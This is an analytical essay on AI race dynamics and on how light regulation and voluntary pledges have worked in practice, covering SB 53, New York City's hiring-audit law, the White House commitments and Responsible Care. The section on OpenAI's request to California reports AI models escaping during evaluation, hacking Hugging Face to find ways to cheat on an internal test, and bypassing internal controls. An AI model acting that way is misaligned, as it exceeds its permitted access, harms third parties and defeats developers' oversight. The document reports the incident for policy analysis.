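Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

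Rival developers may not need rules if each can see what the other is doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing what safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

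A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress therefore raises its profit at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Suppose α is 20% a year at full speed, β is 10%, and the safety threshold moves at half of full speed (g = 1/2). If a firm slows to the threshold's pace while its rival keeps racing, it loses (1 − g)α, or 10 percentage points of annual profit growth. If the rival slows down too, the firm loses only (1 − g)(α − β), or 5 points.

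These two costs determine which outcomes are possible. The table gives values in multiples of current yearly profit, assuming that the yearly risk of disaster is constant above the threshold, both firms start exactly at the threshold, and both discount the future by 20% a year.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Both race | Both keep pace with safety | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing |
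| 6% | 6.3 | 6.7 | Either |
| 12% | 4.5 | 6.7 | Keeping pace |

In the middle row, both firms prefer to keep pace with safety, but each will race if it expects the other to. They need a reason to trust each other more than they need a penalty. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in this range, each firm's threat to race forever if the other speeds up is enough to sustain restraint. A law could also help just by making each firm expect the other to hold back.

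Restraint is harder once capability is well above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the risk from existing models, so a leading developer whose capabilities are far enough ahead of safety may prefer to keep racing than wait for safety to catch up.

Hidden capabilities also make restraint harder. If firms see a rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't erase after discovering it. At a yearly risk of 6%, the formula in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* implies that restraint survives a discovery delay of up to about 17 months. At 8%, it survives a delay of more than five years, because firms fear a race more. Below 5%, restraint fails however short the delay, and at 10% or above it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, with access to a firm's internal research, could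 shorten the delay.

*Racing to Ruin* examines what happens if stopping is permanent. Each firm then wants to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. If that confirmation takes long enough, both may race until a disaster happens.

Greater danger encourages restraint in some models but not in others. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race, because the same loss appears in every firm's payoff and cancels out. If a disaster is 20% likely whoever deploys first, a firm faces that risk whether it wins or loses, and only the prize depends on its choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger encourages restraint because firms that slow down avoid it. The models therefore differ in whether a developer believes its own restraint would change the outcome.

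Competition can make firms deploy AI too slowly as well as too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms rush, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

### Binding promises or penalties for everyone

A government that wants to slow a race between developers may not know whether the race is dangerous. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares penalizing every developer that skips precautions with penalizing only those that break a promise to take them.

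Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 per round of work, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If both take precautions, they share the prize and get about 50 each, since the precautions cost little. A developer that skips them finishes sooner, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it, but it may lose everything in a disaster.

If the risk of disaster is 50%, a careless developer facing a careful one expects 75 and leaves the other with almost nothing. If both are careless, each expects 37.5. Both would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to be careless. If the risk is only 20%, two careless developers expect 60 each, more than if both were careful. Carelessness is better for the pair when the risk is below 1 − 1/s, or 33% here, where s is the speed of a careless developer. Above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% here, precautions spread without any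 rule.

Penalizing every careless developer helps between 33% and 78%, but below 33% it does harm by discouraging faster work that would have benefited both developers. Han and colleagues instead let developers sign a safety agreement before the race. It takes effect only if both sign. A developer that refuses faces no penalty, but it can't count on the other being careful.

At a risk of 50%, signing and keeping the promise brings 50, while refusing brings 37.5. Signing and cheating brings 75 before any penalty, so the penalty must exceed 25 to deter cheating. At a risk of 20%, both developers prefer to refuse, which brings 60. The agreement therefore applies where it is useful, and the government does not have to estimate the risk. In calculations with 100 developers that copy successful strategies, Han and colleagues find that binding agreements lead to good outcomes in all three ranges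 of risk.

A good outcome here means one that is good for the developers, because the model leaves out harm to anyone else. If a disaster also caused 200 in harm to other people, two careless developers with a 20% risk of disaster would gain 20 between them and impose an expected loss of 40 on others. A blanket penalty would then be better than an agreement they would both refuse to sign.

### Two reasons to ask for a rule

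One reason developers may support regulation is that a common rule frees each firm from having to match its rivals' carelessness. In the five-firm race, each firm gains about $2 billion from the limit on speed, and none has to leave the market. Safety floors can serve the same purpose for a model maker and an application builder that can't trust each other's promises.

The other explanation is that the rule burdens rivals more. Suppose an established developer earns $100 million a year, and a newcomer would earn $15 million and reduce the established firm's profit to $70 million. A rule that costs each of them $20 million would make entry unprofitable for the newcomer. The established firm would then earn $80 million instead of $70 million, even if the rule didn't reduce risk.

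A developer may have both motives, and a firm that wants its rivals to take expensive precautions will usually also benefit from their higher costs. But the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | A common rule frees the firm | The rule burdens rivals more |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms it wants the rule to cover | Its closest rivals | Small firms and newcomers too |
| What enforcement it wants | Enough to make rivals more careful | Enough to make rivals pay |
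| How its closest rivals react | They support the rule | They oppose it if it costs them more |
| Its view of an expensive rule that doesn't reduce risk | It opposes the rule | It may support the rule |

The last row would be the best test, but companies seldom have to take a public position on a rule that everyone agrees is useless. Private lobbying would also be good evidence. If a developer publicly supports a law while asking legislators to remove its audits, it probably supports the law for some reason other than making its rivals safer.

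### OpenAI's request to California

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The escaped models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

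A month later, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53. In a LinkedIn post, it said developers should have to monitor their most advanced models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it also asked for stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

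The request would have closed a gap in SB 53, which didn't cover the July attack. But it was narrow, because it wouldn't have covered a model that deceived its developer or sabotaged an internal experiment unless the model also threatened another organisation.

Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, thinks the changes could create a "moat" around established companies. Monitoring requires staff, technology and committees, which large companies can more easily afford (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it wanted fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

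But SB 53's main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue, so the amendment would do little to keep out start-ups unless California later lowered that limit. OpenAI didn't ask the state to lower it. In September its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules that would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups or small developers (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This fits the common-rule explanation better. The amendment could still give OpenAI a moat against other large companies, since one with $600 million in revenue would find the same monitoring much harder to afford than OpenAI would.

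OpenAI's spending fits both explanations. The company said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute". A developer that has already paid for safeguards is at a disadvantage until its rivals pay too. But it would also lose little from a law requiring them, and could use it to raise its rivals' costs.

The evidence on enforcement is mixed. In the September statement, Lehane backed two California bills on independent assessment, one to designate qualified organisations and another to set independence requirements for auditors. Both could help show whether rivals' safeguards are real. But he didn't ask for larger fines, and neither Engadget nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports such a request in August. A rival might ignore an expensive monitoring duty because SB 53's fines are low, so a company that mainly wanted its rivals to be careful would have good reason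 to ask for larger ones.

Close rivals have supported some regulation too. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said regulators should be able to update the rules as technology changes. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing development so that safety work could catch up, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. We would expect this if the leading firms felt trapped in a race, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's amendment, which those rivals might still dislike.

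Neither explanation is needed to account for the timing. OpenAI made the request in the same month that California's Attorney General announced an investigation, when the company had an obvious reason to look responsible. Asking for a law also takes little effort, so it is a weak signal of a company's intentions. But OpenAI was already praising state safety laws on 15 July, six days before it disclosed the attack (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*), so its change of position wasn't only a reaction to bad publicity.

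The common-rule explanation fits OpenAI's request somewhat better, mainly because the company wants to exempt small firms. A stronger test would be whether OpenAI supports a bill that is close to passing and includes expensive monitoring, independent checks and penalties large enough to matter. Its record gives some reason to doubt that it would. In September Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", although the company had lobbied against it in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

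### Moving away and lobbying

A common rule prevents a race between firms only if it applies to all of them. Suppose one of the five firms moves to a country without the 10% limit on speed and spends 22% of its resources on speed, raising the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 14%. The firm expects to gain about $1.2 billion, compared with $0.7 billion under the rule, so it will leave if moving costs less than about $0.5 billion. The four that stay expect to gain almost nothing. They are still better off than with no rule, but each now has a reason to follow the first firm or demand a weaker limit.

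A rule that applies to everyone who sells in a place is harder to escape, because a firm would have to give up its customers there, not just move its head office. California's Scott Wiener dismissed the fear that companies would leave the state over the earlier bill, SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he also noted that OpenAI's letter against the bill "doesn't criticize a single provision". Threatening to leave can be useful in lobbying even if no company intends to go, since legislators can't easily tell which threats are real.

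Governments compete as well. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that countries use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote their own interests, while companies try to shape those rules or capture the regulators. When countries share one set of rules, firms have less opportunity to shop for a lenient regulator and avoid the conflicting requirements that arise when each country writes its own. Lancieri expects groups of countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules, but thinks the high stakes will also push governments towards isolation.

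Developers also have a reason to support regulation that replaces many rules with one. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. A year later, Lehane hoped that similar state laws would become a national baseline that Congress could adopt. A single standard, strict or weak, would save every developer money, so a company's support for uniform rules is little evidence of how much safety it wants them to require.

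Companies' private requests may reveal more than their public statements, but outsiders rarely see them. Opponents of SB 53 made their case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and conflicting state laws. The governor's office, advocacy groups, academics and technology companies all took part in the discussions that led legislators to weaken the bill. When Winshell asked about the changes that September, Wiener couldn't recall many of the details. Without a record of who requested each amendment, the public can't compare what a developer said about the law with what it asked legislators to remove.

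## What light rules and pledges have changed in practice

Several research teams have checked what firms did after a light rule or voluntary pledge took effect. Those who studied New York City's hiring law, the White House pledges and AI companies' openness mostly counted documents, because outsiders can find those. Only those who studied the chemical industry's 1989 safety code measured whether firms did less harm.

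### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

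The audit compares how often the tool favours different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40/50, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law makes employers publish the ratio but doesn't forbid a low one.

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

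An employer that posted nothing may not have broken the law, so these figures don't show how many employers disobeyed it. The employer might not use such software, or it may send its notices to applicants by email, which the law allows. It may also have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% on an interview has to commission an audit, but it wouldn't have to if it used the same software and reversed those weights.

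Other explanations would probably involve a breach. The employer may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have kept the results private, or may have put the documents where hardly anyone will find them.

Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. 14 audit reports would mean a compliance rate of 70% if 20 of the 267 employers used software that the law covers, but only 7% if 200 did.

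The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City. That change may not have reduced discrimination, because the law doesn't make anyone audit human recruiters.

The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Lyon and Maxwell's model of selective disclosure predicts this pattern when the penalty for hiding bad news is small.

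The penalty is small compared with the cost of a discrimination lawsuit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Suppose an employer expects that publishing a ratio of 0.7 would cost it $300,000 in legal claims, and thinks the city has a 10% chance of catching it if it hides the result. Hiding the ratio would then cost at most about $55,000 a year in expected fines. The employer can also avoid learning the ratio by never commissioning an audit.

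Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell graduates, so practice may differ for lower-paid jobs. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send afterwards. Because employers reveal so little, Wright and colleagues couldn't tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

State auditors later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that most of the auditors' test complaints by telephone never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the responsible agency. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The auditors also concluded that the agency could look for violations without waiting for complaints but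 rarely did. Wright and colleagues had thought it could act only on complaints.

The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found very little wrong, but the state auditors found 17 potential violations, including problems with the data and auditors' independence. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, so the review couldn't have caught an employer that ignored the law altogether.

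In its reply, the agency said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But when complaints get lost and a missing notice doesn't prove a violation, there would be little evidence even if most employers were breaking the law. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full, including better tracking of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a way to find unreported violations.

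### Keeping promises to the White House

AI companies' voluntary pledges are easier to study in one respect, because it is publicly known who made them. Fifteen companies made eight pledges to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no items. A company earned a point for an item if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had kept that promise.

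The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 items, and Apple lowest, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Scores also varied widely between pledges. Every company reported what its model could do, which helps sell the model. Companies scored lowest on showing how they protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17% on this pledge, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

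A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight pledges was about public reporting and companies have some reason to keep security measures private. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for protecting model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

High scores can also be misleading. Companies scored best, averaging 92%, on helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

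Vague wording made the scoring harder. Companies had promised, for example, to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which work to prevent misuse of their products. The researchers gave a point only if a company named such a team and showed that it had resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection qualified. Two people scored each item independently, agreed on 76% of their 480 judgements, and settled the rest by discussion.

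The seven companies that signed the pledges first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the pledges better. If so, the gap may have existed before anyone signed. The researchers didn't score the companies before they signed, so the scores can't be used to measure what the pledges changed.

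### Three years of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, from training data to safety tests. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

Much of this rise and fall comes from changes in the index. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to send in reports, and companies revealed new information about 17 of the 100 items on average. In 2025 the researchers added new topics and made many items stricter, leaving only nine unchanged. For example, a developer could no longer earn a point by describing a language model's ability as "text generation". The researchers also scored several companies for the first time that year.

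There are also signs of a real decline. Scores fell at six companies that the researchers had assessed the year before, with drops ranging from 2 points at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral, although the stricter items probably explain part of that. Disclosures that a company stopped making are better evidence. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though its score that year was among the highest. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached sent reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did.

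The table shows how many of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published various kinds of information relevant to safety.

| Information | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| A list of the risks the company considered | 9 |
| A list of safeguards built into the model | 8 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Thresholds at which a risk becomes too high | 7 |
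| Results of risk tests, published when the model came out | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat the risk tests | 1 |

More companies described their risks and safeguards than published evidence about them, although the evidence would tell outsiders more.

A disclosure score can improve without any change in safety, as the figures for theft show. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of measures against theft at 11 of 16 companies, but a year later 8 of 13 described theirs. Wan and colleagues say this was partly because the index led companies to make new disclosures. Some companies may also have improved their security, but they could have earned the same point by publishing a web page about old measures.

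All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may be better placed than the public to ask for information before they buy.

The index can't yet show what the new laws have done. Companies and researchers prepared the reports behind the 2025 scores in May and June of that year, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August and before SB 53 took effect. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, but this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign. The 2025 scores will be most useful as a baseline for later editions.

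### What happened to pollution under Responsible Care

Self-regulation has a longer record in the chemical industry, where researchers could compare companies' promises with their pollution. In the 1980s a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the main US trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made all of its members join. It had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

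King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a programme that resembles today's rules on safety frameworks. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" without saying how much, so a company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper.

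Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. The association could expel a member but had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox set out two predictions about such a programme. The first is that members will improve even without penalties, because they learn from each other and don't want to look bad to their peers. The association held thousands of meetings a year where this could happen. The second is that some companies will join for the reputation and change nothing. The programme then acts as a "smoke screen" that makes careless members look like careful ones, which is the pooling outcome in Spence's model.

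Large companies and heavy polluters both had reasons to join. A giant such as DuPont suffers so much when the industry's reputation is damaged that improving it may be worthwhile even if smaller firms do nothing. A heavy polluter could hope to avoid notice among the other members or to learn from better-run ones. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found signs that the companies that joined tended to be those that had more difficulty reducing pollution.

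King and Lenox's results did not support the hopeful prediction. In one analysis, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for lasting differences between firms, membership had no clear effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider this evidence inconclusive because few plants joined or left during the study and the figures for plants' output were unreliable.

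Their own study covered 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. At first sight, the programme seems to have worked. During the 1990s, air pollution per worker, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% a year among other firms.

But members had chosen to join, and they differed from non-members in other ways, such as their size and which chemicals they made. To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked at conditions at each firm's other plants. If local pressure makes a company clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure doesn't directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant also gets cleaner, the programme is a likely cause.

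On this comparison, members' plants did no better than similar non-member plants. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's usual improvement. The programme appears to have reduced pollution at a small group of plants and increased it at a much larger group.

The method has weaknesses. It assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, and it uses the number of employees as a rough measure of output. If the programme spread good practice to non-members as well, the comparison would miss that benefit. The study covers only routine pollution, so it can't show whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely. Similarly, a study of everyday AI errors couldn't show whether AI rules made a disaster less likely.

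These results apply to the programme's early years. By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Gujarat experiment, factories polluted less once their auditors became more independent. This suggests that outside checks could have helped, although Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters.

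### How the work looks from inside a company

Public documents also don't show what engineers do every day. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI at companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" here includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Two-thirds of the studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average.

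The review found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and that companies had made it a more regular and professional activity, with wider use of toolkits and guidelines. But many practitioners still lacked training or support from their organisation, and general-purpose tools often didn't suit their products. So a company can adopt a guideline that its engineers lack the time and skills to apply.

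This is good evidence that companies do more of this work than they used to, but weak evidence about harm. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, and interviewees may describe their work too favourably. The studies also focus on Western companies, and only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, though they emphasise poor training and uneven support, which reflects badly on the industry.

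Deng and colleagues advise regulators to judge what companies achieve, not just whether they follow procedures. They also think a law can start to work before it takes effect, because companies that expect it begin to build capacity.

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) worked with a start-up that makes training and support software for industrial workplaces. Its products weren't classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case that changed. The researchers turned the relevant articles into 14 requirements. At a workshop, three groups of engineers compared the requirements with their current work, suggested ways to meet them and prioritized the suggestions.

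Some requirements matched what the engineers already wanted to do for the product, so the law gave them another reason to do it. Others described work they were already doing. The engineers saw the rest as administrative overhead, particularly requirements meant to let someone else verify the work.

These reactions correspond to a rule's different effects. A requirement that also improves the product adds little net burden, so engineers are likely to take it seriously. A requirement they already meet, such as a minimum safety standard below current practice, changes nothing. Engineers are most likely to comply in name only when they see a rule as just paperwork.

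However, engineers' opinions are a poor guide to which requirements a law should drop. Keeping a record that lets an inspector check a test takes the engineer time and mostly benefits outsiders. It also raises the chance that someone will catch a false claim. If legislators removed every duty that engineers regarded as box-ticking, it might become impossible to tell whether companies performed the others. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos instead recommend helping engineers understand whom each requirement protects.

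Their study covers a single company with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so colleagues may have been polite about the requirements, although an outside researcher helped run the workshop. The company already held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the researchers point out that such a certificate doesn't ensure that engineers know what the law requires of each product.

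### Do light rules lead to stricter ones?

A rule that does little by itself may still be worth having if it helps bring about a better one. Michael Dickens, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, examines this argument in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026). Dickens uses "weak" for rules far short of such a ban, including disclosure laws like SB 53, whistleblower protections and chip export limits. Some of these rules do change what companies do, so "weak" has a broader meaning here than in the economic models.

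Dickens sees only small direct benefits from light rules. Compulsory testing might catch a catastrophic problem, but an AI system capable of causing human extinction could probably fool the test. The indirect benefits look larger. A future ban would need officials who know which companies can build the most advanced systems, and monitoring under a light rule would help officials gain that knowledge. A public standards body could work out which safety practices are best and settle who oversees companies. Published tests and whistleblower protections would also make the public more likely to hear about a frightening incident in time to act.

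Campaigners who work on a light rule have less time for a strict one. Politicians may also feel they have dealt with the problem, an effect Dickens calls "regulation fatigue". A law that makes companies follow their own safety frameworks may lead them to write weak ones.

Supporting a light bill sometimes takes little or no attention from a stronger one. Dickens notes that this was the case for organisations that could publicly support SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither was competing with a stronger bill. That was true at the final vote, but less true earlier, when legislators were still deciding whether SB 53 should include audits and larger fines.

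How much fatigue matters depends on how much more harm the strict rule would prevent than the light one. Suppose a light rule would prevent $20 million of AI harm a year and a strict rule $500 million. If the strict rule has a 30% chance of passing, its expected benefit is $150 million a year. Passing the light rule first raises the total expected benefit to $164 million if that chance stays the same, and to $188 million if it rises to 35%. But if the chance falls below about 27%, passing the light rule first lowers the total expected benefit.

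No study can detect a change of three percentage points in how likely a legislature is to act. The most rigorous evidence Dickens found is a 1983 review of research on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and some suggested the opposite effect. Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong ones much better, but calls the arguments far from definitive.

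The history of Responsible Care is also inconclusive. The programme gained outside verification, but only after about 13 years. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research, based on the trade association's confidential documents, that concluded the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Meanwhile, policymakers recommended it as a model for other industries, although there was little evidence that it worked. A weak programme can reduce officials' will to regulate an industry by leading them to believe it is improving.

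Illinois followed California and New York with an AI law that also requires yearly audits. This looks like a step from a light rule to a stricter one, but the idea of audits didn't depend on California's SB 53 passing, because the state's legislators had considered them before dropping them from the bill. The companies that made the White House pledges said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has still not passed such a law, and nobody can say whether it would have done so without the pledges.

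New York City's hiring law has both hindered and helped oversight. Its loose definition of which tools it covers left so little evidence of violations that the city's agency could defend its light enforcement. But the law also gave Wright's students documents to look for and state auditors a programme to inspect, and their criticism led the agency to promise improvements. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) then ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. If the study examines who gets hired and promoted, it could begin to measure discrimination, which the audits and notices alone could not do.
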